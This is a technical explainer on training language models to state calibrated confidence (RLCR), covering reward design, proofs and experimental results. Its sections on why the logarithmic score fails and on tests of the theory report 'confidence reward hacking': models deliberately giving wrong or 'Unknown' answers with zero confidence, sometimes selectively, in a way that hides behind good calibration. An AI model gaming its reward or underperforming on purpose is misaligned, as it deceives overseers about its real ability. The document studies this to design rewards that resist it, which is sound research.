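# Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR)

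## Why rewarding only correct answers produces overconfident models

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) trains language models to give, with every answer, a probability that the answer is correct. Researchers at MIT introduced it in 2025 as a change to the way developers train models to reason. The usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. RLCR subtracts a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence therefore receives a much larger penalty than the same answer given with 20% confidence.

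A model's stated confidence matters to anyone who has to act on its answer. A doctor who reads "95% sure" from a system that is right half the time has no reason to seek a second opinion. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, therefore describes such a system as more dangerous than one that simply gets the answer wrong.

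### How the training works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before giving a final answer. Developers improve this reasoning by reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, a program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, named one variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR scores answers with a mechanical check, such as comparing a numerical result with the known solution, whereas the older practice used a second model that imitated human preferences. In the form discussed here, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

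Rewarding correct answers is a crude way to train a model, but it works very well. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had only been through pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and gave it no human-written solutions. They rewarded correct final answers and a fixed layout, but did not score the reasoning itself. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

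Their algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers, sixteen in the case of DeepSeek-R1. GRPO calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of sixteen answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, with limits on how far the model can move in one step and how far it can drift from a reference copy. When all sixteen answers are right, or all sixteen are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the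 update.

### What a guess earns

The reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning. A correct answer earns 1 whether the model reached it through careful work or by luck.

If the model can only guess at a question and one of its sixteen responses happens to be correct, that response has an advantage of +3.87. This is more than twice the advantage of each correct answer in the earlier example, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies rare successes. If one of the other fifteen responses is "I don't know", it earns 0 and has an advantage of −0.26, the same as the wrong answers. The update therefore makes "I don't know" less likely and the lucky guess much more likely.

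*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes this point more generally. It follows a 2025 preprint by the same four authors, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and is about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. The paper defines a binary grader as one that gives each response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Under such a grader, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Some response must be correct and there are finitely many candidates, so the test-taker must think at least one has a chance above zero. The expected score of that response is then above zero, while an abstention always scores zero. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than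 abstaining. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, compares the situation to a multiple-choice exam on which a wild guess might score and a blank cannot.

The *Nature* paper illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first despite its far larger number of errors. When the prompt explained that only correct answers earned credit and invited a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had trailed earlier because it declined more questions rather than because it knew less.

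Most leaderboards rank models this way. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They propose that evaluators state the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The models answered too often even though the penalty was stated, which is fairly direct evidence of overconfidence.

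The *Nature* argument is about how evaluations are scored. Evaluations shape models indirectly, through developers' choices about what to build and release, whereas an RLVR reward changes a model's parameters directly, so the incentive should, if anything, be stronger in RLVR. But RLVR cannot fully explain hallucination. Kalai and colleagues trace its origin to pretraining, where facts that appear only once give the model nothing to generalize from. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

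A model could guess at every question without being overconfident if it accurately said that each guess had a 30% chance of being right. The RLVR reward ignores this stated confidence, so it gives the model no incentive to keep it accurate, but we can't infer from this alone whether the confidence will rise or fall. GRPO could plausibly cause overconfidence because it gives all the tokens of an answer the same advantage, so confident wording around a lucky guess is reinforced as much as the guess itself. Experiments are needed to determine whether calibration actually gets worse. Isha Puri, one of the developers of RLCR, told MIT EECS that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" it.

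### Four ways to grade a confidence

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid illustrated this with weather forecasts. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage. For a language model, write q for the confidence it states and p for the true chance that its answer will pass the check. A model that was perfectly honest about its uncertainty, in this narrow numerical sense, would state q = p on every question. Nobody can observe p for a single answer, only whether that answer was right, so researchers compare many stated confidences with many outcomes.

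A model might answer ten questions and get six right. It states a confidence of 0.9 on five answers, all correct, and 0.3 on the other five, one of which is correct.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Each of the five correct answers at 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, the correct answer at 0.3 contributes 0.49, and each of the four wrong answers at 0.3 contributes 0.09. The sum is 0.90, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.09.

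Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by confidence and measures how far each group's average confidence is from its accuracy. A lower ECE is better. The 0.9 group has an accuracy of 1.0 and the 0.3 group has an accuracy of 0.2, so both are off by 0.1. ECE is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which is 0.10 here.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them and the other four are ties, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92.

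Now keep the same ten answers and change only the confidences.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five answers, 0.3 on five | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The second row has the best ECE because the model repeats its overall success rate on every question, but this doesn't help a user identify which four answers to discard. The first row has a worse ECE but is far more useful. The third row is the overconfident model, and replacing 0.9 with 0.6 throughout would eliminate its calibration error without adding any information about which answers are right. A large fall in ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the AUROC.

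The Brier score penalizes both faults because it is the sum of two parts. If answers are grouped by stated confidence, the first part is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy, and the second is the average of a(1 − a), where a is a group's accuracy. The second part is small when the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores in the table's three rows are 0.01 + 0.08, 0 + 0.24 and 0.09 + 0.24. Moving from the third row to the second removes the first part of the score but leaves the other at 0.24.

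None of the three measures shows whether the model is good at the task. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Its Brier score is also a perfect 0, and its AUROC is undefined because there are no correct answers to compare. Accuracy is therefore needed as a fourth measure.

### From stated confidence to RLCR

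Researchers were training models to state their confidence some years before RLCR. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to write a confidence after its answer. They used supervised learning, in which the model imitates target outputs, and set the target confidence to the model's own measured accuracy. Anyone could read the confidence in the text without extracting it from the model's internal probabilities. The method needs those accuracy figures in advance.

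Reinforcement learning removes that need, because a single right or wrong outcome is enough to score a stated probability. The score must come from a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. *SaySelf* (Xu et al., 2024) used the Brier score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel et al., 2025) used the logarithmic score, which penalizes a stated probability q by −log q when the answer is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong. This penalty grows without limit as the confidence in a wrong answer nears 1, so *Rewarding Doubt* clipped it. Both papers studied tasks that did not require long reasoning, and both rewarded calibration alone, so a model could score well by always answering incorrectly and reporting near-zero confidence.

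By mid-2025, one kind of training rewarded correct answers and ignored confidence, while another rewarded accurate confidence and ignored correctness. RLCR combines the two rewards. Mehul Damani and Isha Puri, doctoral students at MIT, led the work with Stewart Slocum, Idan Shenfeld, Leshem Choshen, Jacob Andreas and Yoon Kim. They released it as a preprint in July 2025, some weeks before the first version of OpenAI's argument about guessing. In 2026 they presented it as *Beyond Binary Rewards* at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference.

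Damani, Puri and colleagues asked whether a single reward could make a reasoning model both accurate and calibrated, without sacrificing either. They also asked whether a model's confidence score improves if the model first writes out what might be wrong with its answer.

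## The RLCR reward and what its proof guarantees

### One training step

RLCR changes the prompt and the reward but leaves the rest of the training procedure largely unchanged. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the prompt specifies four outputs in order: the model's reasoning, a final answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A longer prompt for reading-comprehension questions adds that the analysis should name specific doubts instead of generic ones and mention other approaches that could lead to a different answer, but should not try to repair the solution. A separate reward encourages the model to follow the four-part format.

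The model writes 32 responses to each question. A program checks each answer against the known solution and sets c to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

A correct answer therefore gets a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one gets −q². The table shows the effect on a group of four responses. Its last column is the advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average of 0.17.

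| Answer | Stated confidence | RLVR reward | RLCR reward | RLCR advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | +0.82 |
| Correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.42 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.98 |

Unlike RLVR, RLCR gives confident correct answers a higher reward than hesitant ones, and it gives confident wrong answers the lowest reward. As in ordinary GRPO, the advantage applies to every token of the response, so the same update trains the reasoning, the answer, the analysis and the confidence. Even when all the answers in a group are wrong, RLCR still provides a training signal, because responses with lower confidence receive higher rewards. RLCR omits GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which substantially affects calibration.

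### The expected reward

Earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone let a model score well by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the RLCR reward doesn't create an incentive to do this, and a few lines of algebra explain why.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being marked correct. The reward is 2q − q² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is

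p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence q appears only in the second term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the expected reward otherwise. This proves the first half of the theorem, that the best confidence to state for any answer is its true chance of being correct. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so among answers with honestly stated confidence, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. This is the second half of the theorem.

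For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, a stated confidence of 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.36. Claiming certainty reduces it to 0.20. For an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, the highest expected reward is 0.09, while a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 earns 0. So an answer with any chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error, provided its stated confidence matches that chance. But for very hard questions the difference is tiny. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.01, compared with 0.10 under RLVR.

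The "true" chance p that an answer is correct is defined relative to a predictor with limited information or computing power. Such a predictor can be uncertain about an answer to a mathematics problem even though the answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it, a point the paper acknowledges in a footnote. We can think of p as the share of correct answers among all those that look equally convincing to the model.

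### Why the logarithmic score fails

The first half of the theorem holds for every proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. Whether the second half holds depends on how large the penalty can get relative to the reward for a correct answer.

Let S(q, c) be the penalty for stating q when the outcome is c, and let λ be the payment for a correct answer, which is 1 in RLCR. The reward is λc − S(q, c). A model that states its true chance of success has the expected reward

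W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0)

The question is whether W always rises with p. The printed proof has sign slips at this point, though its conclusion is correct. Differentiating W gives

W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)] − [pS′(p, 1) + (1 − p)S′(p, 0)]

where S′ is the rate at which the penalty changes with the stated confidence. The last bracket is zero. It is the slope of the expected penalty at q = p, and a proper scoring rule has its minimum there. What remains is

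W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

So an answer that is more likely to be correct never has a lower expected reward, provided that S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. That is, a correct answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so RLCR's correctness reward of λ = 1 is just large enough.

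For the logarithmic score, the difference is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed reward for a correct answer can always offset it. If that reward is 1, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and an honest confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0. The model gets a higher expected reward by answering incorrectly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

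In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this behavior confidence reward hacking. They also extend the theorem to rewards in which the amount given for a correct answer can depend on the stated confidence. They show that under any reward that makes honest confidence optimal, a correct answer earns more as its confidence rises and a wrong answer earns less. The gap between the two is therefore smallest near a confidence of 0, so only that case needs checking. If a correct answer stated with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one, the reward gives no incentive to fail on purpose. RLCR just meets this condition, since both answers earn 0 at a confidence of 0.

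In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of models that use external tools, Xuan and colleagues argue that this tie could make learning sensitive to the mix of training data. They try two remedies. One reduces the weight of the Brier term to one third, and the other guarantees every correct answer a reward of at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. The tie doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns expected rewards, but the objection has some merit on hard questions. With a weight of one third, an answer that has a 10% chance of being correct, given with 10% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.07 instead of 0.01. However, the lower weight also weakens the penalty for miscalibration.

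### Tests of the theory

*Beyond Binary Rewards* first tests the prediction on an artificial task. The model sees zero to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and has to guess the next draw. It may also answer −1, which is never correct, with a confidence of 0. Since so few draws reveal little about the probabilities, even the best guess is usually more likely to be wrong than right. The paper reports that a model trained with the Brier version reached 34.4% accuracy, against 20% for random guessing, and an expected calibration error of 0.02. The model trained with the logarithmic version answered −1 almost every time, with an accuracy of 0 and perfect calibration.

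This setting strongly favors reward hacking because the prompt itself gives the model the wrong answer. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one paragraph, the logarithmic version did not collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and its calibration was slightly worse. The developers suggest that hacking depends on the data and model size.

Removing the correctness reward entirely had a much clearer effect. The developers continued training an RLVR model, already trained on HotpotQA, with only the Brier term. Accuracy fell to zero, as the theory predicts, because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

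Applying the calibration reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens prevented the collapse. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and expected calibration error was fairly low at 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR, so the confidences hardly separated correct answers from wrong ones. The developers suspect that a model already trained with RLVR is a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other.

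Tan and colleagues then found confidence reward hacking on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small open model, with several rewards on two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, and on two versions of HotpotQA. In HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two source paragraphs at random, so some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

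| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier term only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Doubling the Brier term breaks the condition in the theorem. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model honestly reports p as its confidence, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. On DeepMath, the model gave up on questions of every difficulty. On HotpotQA-Modified, it gave up selectively, and accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones. In a sample from the last training step, all eight responses to one question named the same company,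 mostly with a confidence of 70 out of 100, while all eight responses to another were variants of "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

This kind of selective hacking could easily go unnoticed. The model's calibration will look excellent, and its overall accuracy may still rise during training because it is improving on the questions it attempts.

The theory is better at identifying which rewards can be hacked than at predicting when hacking will happen. The success rate on hard BigMath questions is well below 50%, yet doubling the Brier term did no damage there. Qwen 3 (4B), a newer model, hacked the reward on HotpotQA-Modified with both the doubled Brier term and the logarithmic score, but with neither on DeepMath. The logarithmic score is also safe if its weight is small enough. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight to about 0.19 and set a minimum confidence of about 0.005, the incentive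 to hack disappeared and accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone.

With Qwen 2.5, RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training in nine of ten comparisons, but never by more than about two points. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 declined to answer 27% of the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified. Correctness-only training cut this to 6%, but RLCR only to 25%. Accuracy on those questions was 18.9% with RLCR and 21.3% with correctness-only training. The theorem rules out any reward for declining, but an attempt that will probably fail earns only slightly more than declining, so the incentive may be too weak to change this behavior. Gemma 4 (E2B) was more accurate with RLCR than with correctness-only training.

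### An average over confidence thresholds

The RLCR reward can also be derived without the Brier score. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being correct is at least t. The threshold penalties Kalai and colleagues proposed for evaluations fit this user. After rescaling, they give 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The model states a confidence q, and the user accepts the answer whenever q is at least t.

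He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, add up this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Thresholds above q contribute nothing, because the user discards the answer. Those below q contribute c − t each, so the total is

qc − q²/2

Doubling this total gives 2qc − q², which is the RLCR reward. For example, at a confidence of 0.7, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.91 and a wrong one gets −0.49.

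*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu et al., 2025) reaches the same formula by starting instead with a reward for answering or abstaining at a given threshold, then averaging it over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The Brier term therefore trains a model for users whose tolerance for error is unknown, counting every tolerance equally. This is a reasonable default for a general-purpose assistant, but it may not be right for a hospital, where nearly all the relevant thresholds might lie above 0.9. Weighting the thresholds differently gives a different reward. Tan and colleagues proved that every reward immune to confidence hacking is a weighted sum of this kind, plus a fixed amount for each outcome that is at least as large for correct answers as for incorrect ones.

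In practice, the stated confidences may be too coarse for some thresholds. He et al. trained their own RLCR model and found that all of its confidences were multiples of 0.1, although the prompt set no limit on decimal places. With that model, thresholds of 92% and 99% would accept the same answers. The reward gives the model little incentive to be more precise, because rounding 0.95 to 0.9 lowers the expected reward by only 0.0025.

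### Whether training reaches the optimum

Theorem 1 identifies the responses with the highest expected reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a training algorithm will find them. GRPO, for example, can fail to find them because it divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time. For each question, all its responses give the same answer, but half state a confidence of 0.8 and half state a confidence of 1. When the answer is correct, their rewards are 0.96 and 1, respectively. When it is wrong, they are −0.64 and −1. The responses stating 0.8 earn more on average, as the theorem requires. But dividing by the standard deviation of each question's rewards makes the advantages +1 and −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.04 or 0.36. The responses stating 1 therefore get the positive advantage on 80% of questions, and training pushes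 the model toward overconfidence.

Bereket and Leskovec analyzed this bias in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). They showed that standard GRPO overestimates the advantage of overconfident predictions even when the reward is a proper scoring rule, and that removing the division makes the updates approximately unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of models that forecast events, confirmed the effect with both Brier and logarithmic rewards. When the division was kept, calibration steadily worsened during training, while accuracy hardly changed. The original RLCR experiments omitted the division, so this bias doesn't affect their results, but anyone who adds the RLCR reward to a standard GRPO setup could lose much of the benefit.

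Training can also get stuck. In one of Tan and colleagues' runs with the RLCR reward, average confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps, even as accuracy improved. In one response, the model explained that a source directly supported its answer, then gave a confidence of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers think it treated the scale as running from 0 to 10. Such a mistake could persist because GRPO compares only responses that the model produces, and if nearly all of them give a confidence of 10, there is little evidence that 90 would get a higher reward. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the affected runs, and they excluded the failed ones from their main results.

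The theorem also does not cover questions unlike those in training. A model could earn the maximum reward on HotpotQA by learning to report low confidence when a paragraph is missing, but that rule would not help with a geometry problem. Only experiments can show whether RLCR teaches a more general ability to recognize doubtful answers, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks often remains high.

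## Calibration and accuracy in training experiments

The experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* start from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining. The developers trained some copies on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and others on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, only one in another third and neither in the rest, so high confidence was often unwarranted.

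The RLVR model never learned to state its confidence, so the developers let it finish its answer and then added the start of a sentence for it to complete with a confidence from 0 to 100. Because this baseline is easy to beat, the paper also includes stronger ones. One is a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B that reads the RLVR model's solutions and predicts whether each is correct. Another is a linear probe, a much simpler predictor that uses only the RLVR model's internal activations.

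The table shows the main results. The "out of domain" figures are averages over six other datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

| Training data and method | Accuracy, in domain | ECE, in domain | AUROC, in domain | Accuracy, out of domain | ECE, out of domain | AUROC, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
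| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR + classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR + probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths: base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Maths: RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths: RLVR + classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
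| Maths: RLVR + probe | 72.9% | 0.13 | 0.65 | 52.5% | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from RLVR's 0.37 to 0.03. The RLVR model's ECE matches its error rate because it was right 63% of the time and its stated confidence was always close to 100%. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error of about three points.

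On mathematics, the classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it requires training and running a second large model. The developers noticed that RLCR's written analyses of mathematical solutions were generic, so they tried a short supervised stage before RLCR, using 500 solutions with critiques written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised in-domain AUROC to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other tasks to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a prompt instruction not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

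The developers repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE was 0.09 for RLCR and 0.38 for RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23 for RLCR and 0.36 for RLVR. RLCR's accuracy was within a point of RLVR's with both models. However, the Qwen3-8B RLCR model's ECE of 0.23 is still poor for the task it was trained on, and AUROC was only 0.58 for both RLCR models.

### Behind the out-of-domain average

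The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model's average out-of-domain ECE is 0.21, about half that of the base model, but this average combines large errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, the model answered 12% of questions correctly and was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, it answered 91% correctly and was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.30. If all the error on each dataset runs in one direction, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79 points.

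RLCR's ECE and Brier score, both 0.21, are only slightly better than those of a model that gave the same answers but always stated a confidence of 50%. That model's ECE on each dataset would be the distance between its accuracy and 50%, which averages about 0.23 when calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. Its Brier score would be exactly 0.25, since the squared error is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. The mathematics-trained RLCR model did worse than the same baseline on both measures, with an ECE of 0.25 against a calculated 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.28 against 0.25.

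But a model that always gives the same confidence has an AUROC of 0.50, while RLCR reached 0.68 after HotpotQA training and 0.60 after mathematics training. These figures average a separate AUROC for each dataset, so they measure how well the model's confidence ranks its answers within a dataset. A model can't raise them just by giving lower confidence on obscure trivia than on common-sense questions. AUROC is therefore better evidence that RLCR taught the model something that transfers, although the transfer is uneven. After HotpotQA training, AUROC was 0.73 on TriviaQA and 0.74 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, but 0.55 on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, with a margin of error of 0.05 for GPQA.

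RLCR also seems to have learned to do more than lower its confidence when a paragraph is missing. A second classifier, trained on HotpotQA with squared error, may have learned to do little else. On GSM8K, which has no supporting paragraphs, the classifier's ECE was 0.63 although 80% of the answers were correct, so it must have given very low confidence to many correct answers. RLCR's ECE on GSM8K was 0.20.

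### The reward and the written analysis

To separate the effect of RLCR's reward from that of its prompt, the developers tested the HotpotQA models with and without the written analysis of uncertainty.

| Model and prompt | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, out of domain | Tokens per response, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
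| RLVR with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLVR without analysis | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. Asking the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA by only 0.03, while the RLCR model kept most of its advantage without the analysis and with less than half the tokens. The developers removed the analysis only at test time, so the comparison doesn't show how an RLCR model trained without it would perform.

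They also tested whether the analyses contain useful information by training classifiers of three sizes to predict correctness, some from RLVR's solutions and others from RLCR's responses with the confidence removed. The two smaller sizes did better with RLCR's responses, but the difference disappeared at seven billion parameters, apparently because a large enough model can find the same signs of error in the solution itself.

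A cruder change to the reward improved calibration much less than RLCR did. The developers trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. When they told it not to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31. With this reward, a model only learns whether its chance of being right is above 50%.

The same experiments also test Puri's remark that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. In domain, RLVR had a lower ECE than the base model, mainly because its accuracy rose. Out of domain, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after HotpotQA training, but the developers had asked the two models for their confidence in different ways. With the analysis prompt, the RLVR model's ECE was 0.39, about the same as the base model's. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for the claim in *On the Pitfalls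 of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics for correctness alone, ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.32 on mathematics tests and rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on other tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning appears to harm calibration on unfamiliar tasks, but the effect seems fairly small compared with the model's existing overconfidence.

### Whether RLCR costs accuracy

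The MIT developers found almost no loss of accuracy. Two groups besides Wang, Luo and colleagues have compared RLCR with correctness-only training on mathematics. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also used Qwen3-8B. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, started from a Qwen model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. All three groups used RLCR as a baseline for their own methods, so they had less reason than the MIT developers to tune it carefully.

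The table gives averages over mathematics tests. The tests differ between groups, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards* | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | 62.1% | 61.0% | 0.13 (from a probe) | 0.19 |

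Average accuracy differs little between RLCR and RLVR, but Ma and colleagues found larger losses for RLCR on the hardest problems. RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 24.1% on the 2025 examination, while RLVR scored 40.0% and 28.3%. RLCR was more accurate on the easier tests. It scored 90.2% on MATH-500, compared with 88.0% for RLVR, and led by two to three percentage points on two sets from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

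Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gap of seven points amounts to about two problems, even though the researchers averaged four attempts. Their other experiments give stronger evidence that RLCR can be less accurate than RLVR. With Llama 3.1 (8B), RLCR scored 28.8% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, compared with 36.3% for RLVR. RLCR was also less accurate on all five mathematics tests with Qwen3-14B and on all three programming tests with Qwen3-8B.

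Asking a model to state its confidence may also lower its accuracy. The RLVR figures in the table come from a prompt that makes this request. Without it, the same RLVR model averaged 60.4%, three points higher. In these experiments, RLCR was therefore about four points less accurate than an ordinary reasoning model that wasn't asked for its confidence.

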